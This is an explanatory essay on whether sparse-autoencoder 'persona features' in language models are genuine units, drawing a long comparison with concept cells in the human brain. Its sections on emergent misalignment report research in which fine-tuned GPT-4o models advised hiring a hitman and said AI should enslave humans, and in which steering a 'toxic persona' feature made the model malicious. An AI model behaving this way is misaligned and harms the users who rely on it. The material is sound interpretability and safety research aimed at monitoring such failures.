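# Are persona features in language models real units or artifacts of the decomposition method?

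## Persona features, sparse autoencoders and three meanings of "real"

A persona feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers interpret as representing a character with consistent traits, such as a toxic speaker or a sarcastic adviser. Nobody writes these characters into the model by hand, so researchers look for them after training, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits the model's activity into many simpler parts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI described a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

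The dispute is over whether a persona feature is a unit the model uses in its computation or a pattern whose boundaries are set by the decomposition method. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about concept cells, human neurons that respond to one person or place. For language models, the answer has some practical importance because developers would like to monitor persona features for early warning that training has gone wrong.

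### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the activation vector. In a large model this list has thousands of entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

Most work in this area assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as a sum, *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, where each *a* is a direction and each *z* is the amount of that concept in the text. A headline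 about a tennis final would have some amount of "tennis", each player's name and "decisive victory", and zero of nearly every other concept.

A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so a network with a few thousand dimensions can't give a separate perpendicular direction to everything that text can be about. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, the concepts whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

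*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two on-or-off features in one dimension, as the first minus the second. Then +1 means the first is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither. A readout that cuts off negative values recovers both features, except when both are present at once and cancel to 0. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand cases, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each. A linear readout recovers at most half. The scheme therefore depends on the features being rare and the readout being nonlinear.

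Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They gave a toy network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

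If superposition does carry over, single neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron doesn't prove superposition, because two concepts stored in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes would also produce neurons that respond to both. The natural next step is to look for directions instead of neurons, which is the purpose of an SAE.

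### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector *h* from a learned set of directions, called its dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, which consists of a direction and a rule for when the feature is active.

The encoder supplies the rule. For every feature it computes a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. What comes out is a long list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each coefficient by its feature's direction *d*, adds everything up, and adds a fixed offset *b*:

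ĥ = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights over a very large number of activation vectors so as to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖*h* − ĥ‖² + α(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the size of each active coefficient, and the researcher sets its weight, α. A common alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients for each token.

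Two-dimensional vectors are enough for an example. Let the dictionary hold three directions of length one: A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). The vector to rebuild is (2.2, 1.6), and there is no offset. Suppose the encoder's sums come out at 1 for A, 2 for B and −1.3 for C. The negative value becomes zero, and the decoder computes

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

The reconstruction is exact, and with α = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The same vector also equals 2.2 × A + 1.6 × C, with a loss of 0.38, so the L1 penalty is modestly lower for A and B. Under TopK with *k* = 2 the two divisions tie, since both are exact and use two directions, and the choice between them depends on the other vectors in the training data. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because any two directions that don't lie on one line can be combined to reach every point of a plane.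 In thousands of dimensions, combinations of a few dozen directions cover almost none of the space, so a successful sparse reconstruction is much less trivial.

An SAE needs the sparsity constraint because it has to infer a long list of coefficients from a much shorter vector, and without some further condition that problem has infinitely many solutions. Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model can't extract for itself, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's activity, and its loss contains no term for what the model does next, so researchers have to check separately whether later layers respond to the features it finds.

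### What the researcher chooses

Before training an SAE, researchers have to choose its type, the layer, the data, the dictionary size and the degree of sparsity. These choices vary a good deal between studies.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | One-layer model, its 512 neurons | GPT-4o before chat training, middle layer |
| Training data | 8 billion activation vectors | About 136 billion tokens |
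| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 features | 2.1 million features |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | TopK, *k* = 64 |

Other types include JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Some of the features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights, even though there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and some features did not reappear.

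### Labels and steering

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To name one, researchers run the SAE over a large collection of text and find the passages that activate it most. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Wang and colleagues used both people and a language model to describe passages from web pages and chat logs, and also listed the vocabulary items that each direction most closely matches.

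The resulting label is a hypothesis based on the feature's strongest activations, and weaker activations may look quite different. For features that track the tone of a long passage, the strongest activation often falls on a word with no obvious connection to the label. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a subtler worry about a "sycophancy" feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active when the model flatters the user, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model's behavior rather than a concept the model represents. Persona features are ambiguous in a similar way. A direction that is active on the speech of nasty characters could stand for a genre, the idea of such a person, or the character the model is currently playing, so calling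 it a persona is already an interpretation.

Steering tests a feature's label by intervention. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to every token's activation vector at that layer and observes how the output changes. In the example above, steering along B with strength 2 moves (2.2, 1.6) to (3.4, 3.2). A negative strength moves the vector in the opposite direction. Amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made Claude talk obsessively about the bridge. Steering too strongly produces nonsense, so Wang and colleagues capped the strength at the point where 10% of answers became incoherent. Ablation is a gentler intervention that subtracts only the feature's current contribution, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive.

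### Emergent misalignment

Persona features attracted attention because of an odd experimental result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to assert that AI should enslave humans and advised a user tired of her husband to hire a hitman. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, or on number sequences full of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produces it.

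In one control experiment, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehavior did not appear. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content. This suggests an explanation in terms of character. A model trained on a wide range of human writing learns to predict the words of villains as well as helpful experts, and a villain might quietly hand over dangerous code. Training on that code might strengthen the model's tendency to write as a villain, including on other subjects. If so, something inside the model should correspond to that character.

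### Three claims about a persona feature

To call such a feature "real" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The **information claim** is that a direction carries information about a persona, meaning that the direction's value differs reliably between texts with the persona and texts without it.

The **uniqueness claim** is that this direction is the right unit, rather than one of several equally good ways to divide the same activity. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the intuition with an example in which "cat" and "car" look like features and "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, yet either pair of directions can rebuild the same vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) discuss a more ambitious version, in which the whole dictionary is a unique and complete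 list of atomic features, and they doubt that SAEs find such a list. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the dictionary is unique if every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a well-behaved set and the data contain enough combinations of those directions. Under these conditions, no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size and sparsity can rebuild the vectors, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many directions. They note that whether real models meet the conditions is an empirical question.

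The **use claim** is that the model's later computation uses this direction in normal operation. Chalmers draws a similar distinction in the philosophy of mind, between theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with and theories on which it represents whatever it drives, and reports that many philosophers now want both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion close to the use claim, from the philosopher Harding, that the system must use the information in a pattern of activity to perform its task.

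A direction can satisfy the information claim without being unique or used by the model. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values are (3, 1) on a villain's speech and (1, 1) on neutral prose, and the next layer takes only their sum. The direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second neuron from the first, gives 2 for the villain and 0 for the neutral text, so it carries the information. It isn't unique, because the first neuron alone (3 against 1) and the sum (4 against 2) separate the texts equally well. The model doesn't use it either, because removing the villain's component along (1, −1) leaves (2, 2), whose sum is still 4. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such directions causally disconnected and point out that the layers of real language models contain very many of them.

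Trained networks show milder forms of the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models to close nested brackets and could read the nesting depth from the activation vectors. On the harder versions of the task, however, removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its partner destroyed performance on distant pairs. Further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism does draw on the depth directions, which makes the result less clear-cut.

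The results for Gemma-2-9B are more graded. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe, a linear readout of whether a statement is true, and looked for SAE features that line up with it. Only about 12% of those features were also among the ones to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features from this overlap flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe favored and 1% for 16 random features. The features that only the probe favored therefore had some effect, but the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered most. The gap between what can be read from a model and what controls its output also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations could be read from all four models tested, but that in Qwen3 14B the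 directions found had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

Bricken and colleagues declined to say in 2023 whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Persona features now have three competing interpretations. The first is that they are units the model uses, so that all three claims hold, at least for the best-attested cases. The second is that the decomposition method produces them. On this view, the model's activity may well carry information about personas, but the sparsity rule, the dictionary size and the researcher's other choices determine where one feature ends and the next begins. The third is that the model uses a subspace of several dimensions in its activation space when it takes on a character, and that a single feature is one of many equally good axes through that subspace.

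## What neurons that respond to one person show about the brain's code

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument since 2005, when researchers recording from epilepsy patients found neurons that fired in response to pictures of one person and almost nothing else in the set. One interpretation is that these neurons are dedicated units, one per person. Another is that each neuron is a small part of a pattern across millions of cells, and looks dedicated only because the patients saw so few pictures.

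### The discovery of concept cells

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of these electrodes also pick up spikes, the electrical pulses of nearby neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such wires to record from eight patients while they looked at pictures. The wires lay in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

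In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had picked after interviewing the patient. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire and soon afterward showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those people or things. Firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the neuron's resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared.

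The recordings contained 993 units, each a set of spikes that researchers attribute to one neuron, or to a few neurons whose spikes they can't separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) gives 1–3% as the typical range.

The most famous unit, in one patient's left hippocampus, fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It produced nearly five spikes per picture, compared with an average of 0.02 before a picture appeared. It was almost silent for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of Catwoman that weren't Berry. A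 photograph and a printed name share no visual feature that could explain this. Similarly, a unit in the hippocampus of a patient who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera".

Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. They were less common than their fame suggests. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing, and eight of those 51 did so for two different people or things. Only eight of the 132 responded selectively to both a person or thing and its written name.

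Neurons that respond to one person resemble grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that would each be the only one to represent a particular thing and would represent nothing else. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a fictional surgeon who cut out the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to the cells for grandmothers.

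Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the label "grandmother cell". Some of their units responded to more than one person or object, such as one that fired to both Aniston and her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, and half an hour of recording can test only a tiny portion of what a patient can recognize. I think their best argument is that if each neuron responded to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a set of a hundred pictures would almost never include it. The researchers kept finding pictures that worked, which suggests that each neuron responds to many things. Later recordings revealed more units that responded to two things, such as one that fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues for grandmother cells, but it also describes a neuron that fired to Oprah Winfrey and, to a lesser degree, to Whoopi Goldberg.

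### How many neurons respond to one concept

The argument from luck can be quantified. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) defines a neuron's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all recognizable things that make it respond. If a person can recognize *U* things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/*U*. At the opposite extreme, a neuron in a fully distributed code responds to half of them, so *a* = 1/2.

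Suppose a patient sees *S* pictures and a neuron responds to *s* of them. If the responses are independent, *s* follows a binomial distribution. Waydo and colleagues start by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

p(*a* | *s*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to pick *s* pictures out of *S*. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. For a neuron that responds to none, the mean is still about 1%, which for someone who recognizes 20,000 things would be 200 of them. A hundred pictures therefore can't distinguish a grandmother cell from a neuron with a couple of hundred triggers.

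Combining many neurons narrows the range of plausible values for *a*. Waydo and colleagues applied a version of the formula for simultaneous recordings to 1,425 units from 11 patients. With the threshold at five standard deviations, the mean estimate of *a* was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. Lowering the threshold to three raised the mean to 1.2%.

The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so about 5 million of them respond to a typical picture if the fraction is 0.54%, and a bit more than 2 million if it is 0.23%. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, a fraction of 0.54% also implies that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

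Such a neuron would still look like a grandmother cell most of the time. With *a* = 0.54% and 88 pictures, the average number in these sessions, the chance of no response is 0.9946⁸⁸, or about 62%. The chance of exactly one response is about 30%, and of two or more about 8%. So nearly four in five of the neurons that respond would respond to only one picture, even though each would respond to about a hundred things out of 20,000.

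For an average session, the model predicts about 16 responsive units, each responding to 1.3 pictures, but the real sessions had about eight responsive units, which together responded to 16 pictures. Waydo and colleagues were satisfied with the model's overall fit, but the gap suggests that neurons differ a good deal in how selective they are, whereas the model gives them all the same *a*.

Later models dropped that assumption. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* fits a distributed population to the cells with two or more responses and finds more single-response cells than this population predicts, so a grandmother-like group remains possible. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) uses newer data and concludes that a small percentage of neurons respond to several pictures in a hundred, while the vast majority respond on average to far fewer than one in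 a hundred. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) replaces the two groups with a continuous distribution, in which neurons respond on average to about one picture in a thousand. By the same arithmetic as before, that would mean about a million neurons per concept and 10 to 30 concepts per neuron, which is still far from a one-to-one code.

Waydo and colleagues regard their figures as upper bounds. An electrode may be within range of more than a hundred neurons but detect only a handful, so the silent ones go uncounted, and pictures of familiar people probably evoke more responses than pictures of unfamiliar people would. The researchers also consider that these neurons might track how recent or familiar something is. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, but a typical picture would still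 activate millions of neurons. The estimate of neurons per concept is therefore more reliable than the estimate of concepts per neuron, which depends heavily on what one counts as the full set of concepts.

### Bowers's defense of grandmother cells

Discover (2009) reported that Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thought his colleagues had given up on grandmother cells too soon. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he defended localist coding, in which each familiar word, object or person has a dedicated unit. In the rival view, distributed coding, a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

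Bowers's main argument was that a neuron can respond to things it doesn't code for. In a well-known computer model of reading, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue" because the words share letters, but that unit still codes for "blue". Similarly, a neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow might still be an Aniston neuron. The millions of neurons active for each picture don't refute localist theory either, since most versions allow many redundant copies of each unit.

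A bigger problem is that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things. Bowers suggested that these might be the same person, but Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that *a* is a fraction of distinct things. If each neuron coded for exactly one of the *U* things a person can recognize, *a* would equal 1/*U*, and a value of 0.2% would mean that a person can recognize only 500 things.

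Plaut and McClelland also argue that "codes for" is a claim about where knowledge is stored. If the unit for "time" is deleted from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, because that unit's connections held all the knowledge about it. Recordings of activity can't show whether a brain cell has this role. They also can't establish that a neuron responds to only one thing. In one study of face recognition, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. A localist would naturally say that the other 849 code for faces that weren't in the set, but the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

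Their last objection is that it's unclear what counts as "one thing". A person can recognize a slice of toast they have never seen, so a dedicated toast unit would have to stand for a class. But toast varies in bread, browning and spread, and however finely the localist divides the class, some further distinction will sometimes matter. Personas raise the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. It isn't obvious whether a sarcastic villain and a violent one are two characters or one character in two moods, so it's also unclear how many units a localist should expect to find.

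In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that the theory was always about familiar items, and that "no one ever claimed there were individual neurons for unfamiliar words". Bowers, Martin and Gale similarly argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the question is how the visual system identifies familiar things. This deals with the unfamiliar slice of toast, but not with the problem of where to stop dividing. The focus on vision also makes concept cells weaker evidence for the theory. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally, so vision doesn't seem to depend on the Aniston neuron.

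Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) also disagreed with Bowers in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, but they doubted that the labels were much use with real data. They proposed measuring how sparse a code is instead. This seems right to me for describing the recordings, though it doesn't settle what the neurons do.

The argument resumed a decade later. Barwich called the grandmother cell a failed idea whose defenders keep adjusting its definition to fit new results. She argued that concept cells belong to a sparse code, in which a small group of neurons responds to each thing and each neuron responds to several things the person has learned to associate, such as Aniston and Kudrow. Roy (2020), in a commentary on Barwich's paper, answered that concept cells and grandmother cells are defined the same way, as selective, abstract cells that respond across pictures, text and sound. Roy added that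 if a single neuron's activity has a meaning, the neuron can't be part of a population code, because in such a code only the whole pattern has meaning.

Roy's second argument doesn't work, because a neuron can be informative by itself even when the code needs more than one neuron to identify something. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of 20,000 things. When it fires, an observer learns that one of those 100 is probably present, which narrows the possibilities a lot but doesn't identify the thing. A second neuron with an unrelated set of 100 triggers would share, on average, only half a trigger with the first, so if both fire, the observer can be fairly sure what the person is looking at.

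### Selection, context and sleep

Researchers usually find concept cells by searching for pictures that activate a neuron and then studying the neurons that responded. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) warn that this method may exaggerate how all-or-none the responses are. They showed the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, to 25 patients and analyzed all 4,917 units. By the usual criterion, 785 units responded to at least one picture, and in the hippocampus 57% of the responsive units responded to just one.

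This agrees with the earlier work, but Reber and colleagues also found that the pattern of activity across all units was more similar for two pictures from the same category than for two from different categories. This was true even among the units that had "not responded", so small changes in firing below the threshold carried information about the category. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (She, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also decoded picture categories from hippocampal neurons, in 24 patients, and found that the information was distributed across the recorded neurons. A catalogue of the selective neurons would therefore miss some of the information about category.

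A concept cell's response could also depend on the situation. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients to see if human neurons do the same. For each session they chose two identities, usually famous people, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator runs into Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls. The patients learned the four stories and retold them over 10 to 15 rounds.

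While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more strongly to one identity than to the other. Of these, 32 (97%) did not respond significantly differently depending on which of the two stories the person or place appeared in. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 during retelling, and none of these differed by story. A decoder that used all the recorded units picked the right identity 84% of the time and the right story 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for both.

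Rey and colleagues chose identities that had driven a recorded neuron in an earlier screening, so we can't infer from the 33 units how common such neurons are. The screening also favored neurons that respond to a person without any story, and would have missed a neuron that fired only to Jackie Chan at a waterfall. The researchers also checked the other 704 units and found none that distinguished the stories during learning. This answers most of the worry, but each session had only four stories, and one exception in 33 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Context-free neurons for people may be only part of the hippocampus's code, since it must also record particular events, and *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports sparse signals for individual remembered items.

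A sleep study from November 2026 shows how much the definition of a concept cell can matter. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, of which 339 responded to at least one picture. They removed 25 units that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units. They counted the 86 of these that also responded to the matching written name as concept cells. Every cell in the final group has exactly one preferred picture because the researchers excluded the others. They acknowledge this, and add that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the picture set had included its preferred concept.

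The patients learned a picture story in the evening and then slept. Neurons for the concepts in the story became active together during slow-wave sleep, particularly during ripples, brief bursts of fast hippocampal activity that many researchers link to storing memories. The order in which the neurons fired did not match the order of the story. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala had also become more active during recall, before the relevant picture appeared.

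This is better evidence for the use claim than a response to a picture, because the cells were active with no picture present and at a time when the brain is thought to be processing the memory. It is still a correlation, and researchers would have to intervene on these cells, for instance with electrical stimulation, to show that memory depends on them.

### When the best code gives each neuron one variable

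The recordings don't explain why a brain would have such selective neurons. Zhou and Klindt (2026) approach this question mathematically in *Complete or Sparse*. They suppose that *n* hidden variables generate the inputs to a network. The network turns each input into the activations of *m* neurons and predicts a label from a weighted sum of those activations. Zhou and Klindt then ask when the best possible network will reveal the hidden variables.

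The answer depends first on capacity. Let *n′* be the number of independent combinations of the variables that matter for the label. If *m* is at least *n′*, then in every optimal network the part of the activity that affects the prediction is a linear mixture of the hidden variables. If *m* is smaller, the best code is generally nonlinear. Even a linear mixture doesn't make individual neurons interpretable, because each neuron can respond to several variables at once.

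Zhou and Klindt prove that under stricter conditions each neuron carries exactly one variable, though possibly at a different scale. The network must have exactly as many neurons as there are variables, and all of the variables must matter. Both the variables and the activations must be non-negative, as firing rates are. Among equally accurate codes with the same overall variance, the network must also use the one with the lowest average squared activation.

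A simplified case with two neurons shows why the last two conditions matter. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The average square of a quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so an unmixed code, with one variable per neuron, has an energy of (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 4. If the neurons instead carry 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂ and 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂, their variances are still 1, but their means rise to 1.4, and the energy becomes 2 × (1 + 1.96) = 5.92. A third code, 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂ and 0.6*z*₁ − 0.8*z*₂, also has an energy of 4. However, its second neuron goes negative whenever *z*₂ exceeds 0.75*z*₁, and firing rates can't be negative, which leaves only the unmixed code.

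In simulations with sparse, non-negative variables, networks with non-negative activations slowly came to represent one variable per neuron, while networks without that constraint kept mixing variables. The theorem could explain why grandmother-like cells exist, but it applies only when there is a neuron for every variable, and it doesn't show that the hippocampus meets its conditions.

Zhou and Klindt also treat a case with more variables than neurons, which is closer to language models. Here the label depends on the variables only through a compressed measurement. If at most *k* variables are active at a time, and any two different sets of such values give different measurements, the activations still determine every variable uniquely, though no single neuron has to correspond to any of them. A method that looks for sparse solutions, as an SAE does, may then recover variables that don't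 correspond to individual neurons.

The three directions from the earlier SAE example, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), illustrate the condition. If only one variable is active at a time, the vector (1.2, 1.6) can only be 2 × B. If two can be active, a vector such as (2.2, 1.6) can be divided exactly in more than one way, as before.

Even when the activity has one right division, a trained dictionary may only approximate it. Zhou and Klindt simulated a system where such a division exists. They trained a sparse decoder with access to the true variables, and it recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that access reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active.

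They also tested on real systems the prediction that neurons with a single, clear meaning are more likely to have a close counterpart in another network. This was true in all twelve comparisons among four vision models and, more weakly, in language models. In two macaque monkeys, the correlations were small (0.16 and 0.14), and neither was statistically significant.

I would worry most about the assumption that sparse hidden variables exist at all. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their framework and "perhaps a philosophical question". The assumption seems more doubtful for personas. A topic like tennis is absent from most text, but nearly all text has a speaker of some kind, who usually has several traits at once, so it is less clear that only a few persona variables would be active at a time.

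### From concept cells to persona features

Researchers who study language models can run an SAE over billions of tokens, whereas a patient sees about a hundred pictures, so they are much less likely than neuroscientists to mistake a unit with many triggers for a unit with one. But they may still lack the right contrasts. The Halle Berry result was convincing partly because the test set included a Catwoman who wasn't Berry. A comparable test of a "toxic persona" feature would include a kind character who swears a lot and a cruel one with perfect manners, since more passages in which cruelty and crude language go together wouldn't separate the two.

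Selection is a bigger problem for features than for neurons because there are many more candidates. Someone who searches 2.1 million features for one that is active on villains will probably find something, and the passages used to find it are poor evidence for its label. The 2005 experiment dealt with this by testing the neurons again with new pictures of the same people, and a feature could be tested on new passages in the same way.

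An observer can read a person's identity from a few concept cells, which supports the claim that these cells carry information about identity. But the supposedly unresponsive neurons also carry information, and the role of concept cells in memory is still partly inferred. Similarly, if a persona feature reliably detected villains, we still wouldn't know whether the model has other, equally good signals, or which of them its later layers use.

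An important limit of the comparison is that a neuron is a physical cell, which exists whether or not anyone has interpreted it. Researchers can make mistakes when working out which spikes came from which neuron, but there is a physical fact about which neuron produced each spike. An SAE feature is inferred from activity, and its direction depends partly on the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the random seed. Bowers and his critics could disagree about what the Aniston neuron codes for while agreeing that the neuron existed, whereas the dispute over persona features includes whether the units exist at all.

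Even though a brain cell physically exists, it may not be the right unit for describing the brain's code. A direction or region in the activity of many cells might describe the code better. In a language model, the closest counterpart to a brain cell is one of the network's own neurons, not an SAE feature, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as Bricken and colleagues found with one they described.

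## The view that persona features are units the model uses

The case for calling an SAE feature a real unit has to come from what the model does when the feature is more or less active, because a feature isn't a physical thing like a neuron. The best evidence of this kind comes from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o, which found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) finds similar features in four open-weight models and calls the explanation built on them a leading account of emergent misalignment.

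### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues first trained a large set of misaligned models. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and answer them in three ways: correctly, with obvious errors and with subtle errors. A ninth subject, code, had only a correct and an insecure version. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect or insecure datasets produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.

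To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. Another model graded the answers for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%. Models trained on bad advice about health, cars, math or science scored between 56% and 71%, and the insecure-code model scored about 20%.

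The researchers then used model diffing, which compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning. They had trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using pre-training text, and kept its dictionary fixed. They ran it on the chat model before and after each fine-tuning, averaged each feature's coefficient over the tokens of the 44 conversations, and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after. They then averaged this difference over the nine models trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features by the result. A feature's number is its rank, so #10, the toxic persona feature, had the tenth-largest increase.

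A feature can increase without affecting behavior, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, tried 15 strengths for each, and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers within the 10% limit. The rest of the study focused on the ten features with the largest effect at their chosen strengths.

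Nine features increased more than #10 did, and none of them made the final ten. The effects of steering also fall off quickly within the ten. Feature #10 raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, the next three reached 43%, 38% and 23%, and the last five stayed below 10%. If strong steering in any direction at the middle layer could make GPT-4o malicious, many more of the candidates would have done so. This is some evidence that the top few features are more than arbitrary directions.

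### The toxic persona and the sarcasm features

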